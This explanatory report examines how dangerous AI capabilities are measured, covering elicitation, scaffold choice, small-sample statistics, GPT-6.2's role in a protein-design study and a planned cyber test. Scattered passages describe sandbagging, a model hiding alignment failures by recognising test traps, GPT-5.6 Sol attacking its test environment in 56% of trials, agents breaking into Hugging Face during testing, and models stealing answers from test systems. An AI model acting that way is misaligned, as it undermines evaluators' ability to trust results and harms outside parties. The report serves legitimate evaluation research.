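*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a system's best performance. OpenAI's framework calls for the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should also consider training the model further on the task, as a misuser could. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology tests run with OpenAI's content filters switched off. With the filters on, the scores would have partly measured the filters. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before on three of its four knowledge tests.

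Google warns that its results should be interpreted with caution because other groups may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. It makes an exception for speeding up AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence.

Psychometric methods don't fit well here because they usually average over partners, while a misuser can try several and keep the best. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time in an average scaffold, which is −1.39 logits. Bulut estimated that pair effects on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of 0.54 logits. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the best of ten scaffolds gives

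−1.39 + 1.54 × 0.54 = −0.56 logits, or about 36%

Luck and data errors inflate Bulut's estimate. The last column of the next table shows the result if half the variance is noise.

| Scaffolds tried | Best result, standard deviation 0.54 | Best result if half the variance is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 28% | 26% |
| 10 | 36% | 31% |
| 30 | 43% | 35% |
| 100 | 49% | 39% |

These figures cover only how well a scaffold suits the model, but some scaffolds are also better with every model. In the connected core of Bulut's data, scaffold and pair effects together have a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits, which would raise the best of ten to about 57%. All these numbers come from ordinary programming tasks, so they show how large the effect could be and don't predict the success of an attack.

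A misuser has to find out which scaffold works best before they can choose it. This is fairly easy in hacking, where an attack on a test machine either works or doesn't, but much harder in biology, where a failed attempt may take weeks and reveal little about what went wrong.

Searching for the best scaffold can inflate the reported score. If ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 20% and each gets 100 runs, the highest observed score will be about 26% by luck alone. Testers should therefore retest the top-scoring scaffold on new tasks and report only the second score.

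### Where psychometric models come under strain

Item response theory was developed for tests that thousands of people take, but a dangerous-capability test may have results from only ten models. In the Rasch model, the standard error of a task's difficulty is at least 2/√N logits for N test takers. That minimum is 0.06 with 1,000 test takers and 0.63 with ten. With ten models, the 95% interval therefore extends at least 1.2 logits either way, so a model with an estimated 50% chance of completing the task could have a true chance anywhere from about 22% to 78%.

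Running the same ten models more times gives a more precise estimate of how those models perform, but not of how hard the task will be for the next model. Models that share training data or methods may also share blind spots. If their individual quirks on a task correlate at 0.5, ten models provide only as much information about its difficulty as about 1.8 unrelated models would (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). The data also put no upper limit on the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved, and those may be the tasks that matter for a threshold.

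New tests often have few tasks as well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the flaws during training (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With 20 tasks and a score near 50%, the 95% interval is about 22 points either way, and the result may not carry over to other software. OpenAI also used expert-led assessments, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Those attacks are direct evidence about the threshold, and interpreting them doesn't require an ability scale.

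Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which affects both the test results and how dangerous the copies are together. Suppose a model averages 20% over a set of tasks. If it has a 20% chance on every task, ten independent copies would together solve 89% of the tasks. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten copies would solve only 20%. The model's average is the same in both cases, so testers have to run each task several times to tell them apart.

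A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which evaluators call "sandbagging". If it holds back equally on every task, item response theory will estimate a lower ability. Testers have a better chance of noticing if the model holds back only on dangerous tasks, because they can pair each one with a harmless task of similar difficulty. If a model solves 73% of the harmless tasks and 27% of the dangerous ones, it seems two logits less able on the dangerous ones. Refusals or a real lack of knowledge could also explain the difference, so it would be a reason to investigate, not proof of sandbagging. OpenAI's framework offers two responses: find a way to elicit the model's full performance, or assume a cautious upper limit.

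The same doubt applies to tests of how models behave. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI presents the result as progress in alignment, which is plausible, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same score.

The last difficulty is that even rare successes matter, because an attacker who can retry without penalty needs only a small chance of success each time. If the success rate is one in 400, 1,000 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs with no successes.

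Item response theory can predict the success rate on very hard tasks from results on easier ones, but the prediction depends heavily on the formula. If a model solves half the tasks at one level, the Rasch model predicts that it will solve 0.25% of tasks that are six logits harder. If success falls off only 70% as steeply with difficulty, the figure is 1.5%, six times as high. Estimates from bits of expert help can also be far too low. When successes are rare, it is safer to use these methods to decide where to test more than as evidence that a model is safe.

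### Finding GPT-6.2's part in a protein design

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) reports that the models design proteins "using reasoning and code" and that, in laboratory tests, the proteins bound to five targets. Designing proteins that bind to a chosen target is ordinary medical research, but specialised biology models did part of the work, which raises the same question as in a dangerous-capability test about how much of the result to credit to the GPT-6 models.

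The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that in the first experiment GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins from the structures of the five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and chose which candidates to make. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. The site contrasts this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes.

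That comparison doesn't show that RFdiffusion is better, since the targets and the selection of candidates may have differed. The choice of target matters a great deal. According to the Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), the five targets had 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes. If each target had the same number of designs, the success rates ranged from about 2% to 28%.

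Selection can have just as large an effect. Suppose only 1% of GPT-6.2's original designs would bind, and the selection step keeps half of those but only 4% of the others. Then 0.5/(0.5 + 3.96), or 11%, of the designs that reach the laboratory would bind. Good designs and weak selection could produce the same 11%, so readers can't tell from the published rate how good the original designs were.

A second experiment tested whether the models could write sequences for known structures. In one part, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70%) bound to the target. This is much higher than 10.9%, but the task started from antibody fragments, which may need only modest changes to keep working. The 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how often simple or random changes to the same parts would also work.

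The computer tests also included a different model, OpenAI's most recent internal one. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a given structure, 43.7% of that model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on its three-dimensional designs. The 43.7% is therefore not evidence about the model used in the 35 successes.

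Six runs would show what GPT-6.2 contributed to the first experiment. They should all use the same targets, number of initial candidates and laboratory, and the laboratory's staff shouldn't know which run a protein comes from.

| Shape | Sequence | Selection | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | Specialised model | Specialised model | The result OpenAI reported, as a reference for the other runs |
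| RFdiffusion | Specialised model | Specialised model | Whether GPT-6.2 designs better shapes than a specialised model |
| Simple program without AI | Specialised model | Specialised model | How many successes the other two steps produce from poor shapes |
| GPT-6.2 | Specialised model | Random | How much selection adds |
| GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 | Specialised model | How well GPT-6.2 can replace the specialised model for sequences |
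| GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 | What GPT-6.2 can do without specialised models |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10.9% and 19% at the usual significance level, each run would need about 300 designs, or 1,800 in all. More would be needed if designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. The first three runs are the most useful because they measure GPT-6.2's marginal contribution against both a strong and a weak replacement.

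Which run matters for safety depends on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for biology allows a model to use tools, so the result with specialised models is the relevant one. The comparison with RFdiffusion is needed to judge whether GPT-6.2 adds to what a skilled person can already do with specialised tools. Evaluators already test models with specialised biology tools. In April 2026, SecureBio gave a pre-release model a protein-design workflow that involved them. SecureBio described the model's results on this and other agentic tasks as strong but less conclusive than its results on knowledge tests.

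### A crossed test of a cyber capability

A crossed design suits cyber capabilities better than biological ones, because a computer can check most results and runs need no laboratory. The plan below tests how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. It uses a new model, its predecessor, and an open-weight model that testers can keep as a fixed reference for later years.

Each model works in six scaffolds. One is a minimal reference scaffold, and two are commercial products, one from the new model's developer and one from a competitor. The fourth coordinates several copies of the model, and the fifth adds ordinary security tools. The sixth is adapted to each model by a team of experts. The experts have to spend the same fixed number of days on every model, because extra time would give a model an unfair advantage.

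| Part | Combinations | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models in six scaffolds | 18 | 40 | 3 | 2,160 |
| New model on fresh tasks, in the reference scaffold and its two best others | 3 | 40 | 5 | 600 |
| Ordinary security tools without a model | 1 | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| New model and predecessor on matched harmless tasks, in the reference scaffold | 2 | 40 | 3 | 240 |
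| Total | 24 | | | 3,120 |

The main part gives each model's average score across scaffolds and shows whether particular combinations of model and scaffold do unusually well. The fresh tasks give a fair score for the best combinations. The runs without a model show what the tools achieve by themselves, and the harmless tasks provide a check for sandbagging.

OpenAI has published figures that help to judge whether the plan is large enough. On ExploitGym, another test of this skill, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, both without production safeguards. At the same rates, with 720 runs per model, the 12-point gap would be almost five times its standard error if testers cared only about these 40 tasks, but they want to know about other tasks too. If the true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error rises to about 5.4 points, and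 the gap is only a little over twice the standard error. Extra money would therefore be better spent on more tasks than on repeating the same ones.

Each combination has 120 runs in the main part. At a success rate of 42%, the standard error of its estimated ability is about 0.18 logits, which is small enough to detect a pair effect of 0.54 logits. At a success rate of 2%, the standard error would be 0.65 logits, larger than the effect. Matching the original precision would take about 1,500 runs per combination, or 27,000 for the main part. For such a rare capability, testers would do better to divide the tasks into stages and look for pair effects within stages, while still counting full successes separately.

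These tests need strict isolation. In the incident that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, AI agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The tests should therefore run on a closed network, with monitoring that can stop a run. People should also review how each success came about, because a model that steals the answer from the testing system has not solved the task. They should still report the theft as a separate and possibly more worrying finding.

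Testers should decide before the first run what success rate would count as reaching the threshold. After the runs, they should compare that rate with the upper end of the interval for the best combination on the fresh tasks. If that combination succeeds in half of its 200 runs, the interval reaches about 57% for those tasks and higher for a wider set. With a threshold of 55%, testers could not rule out that the combination reaches it, even though the measured rate is only 50%.
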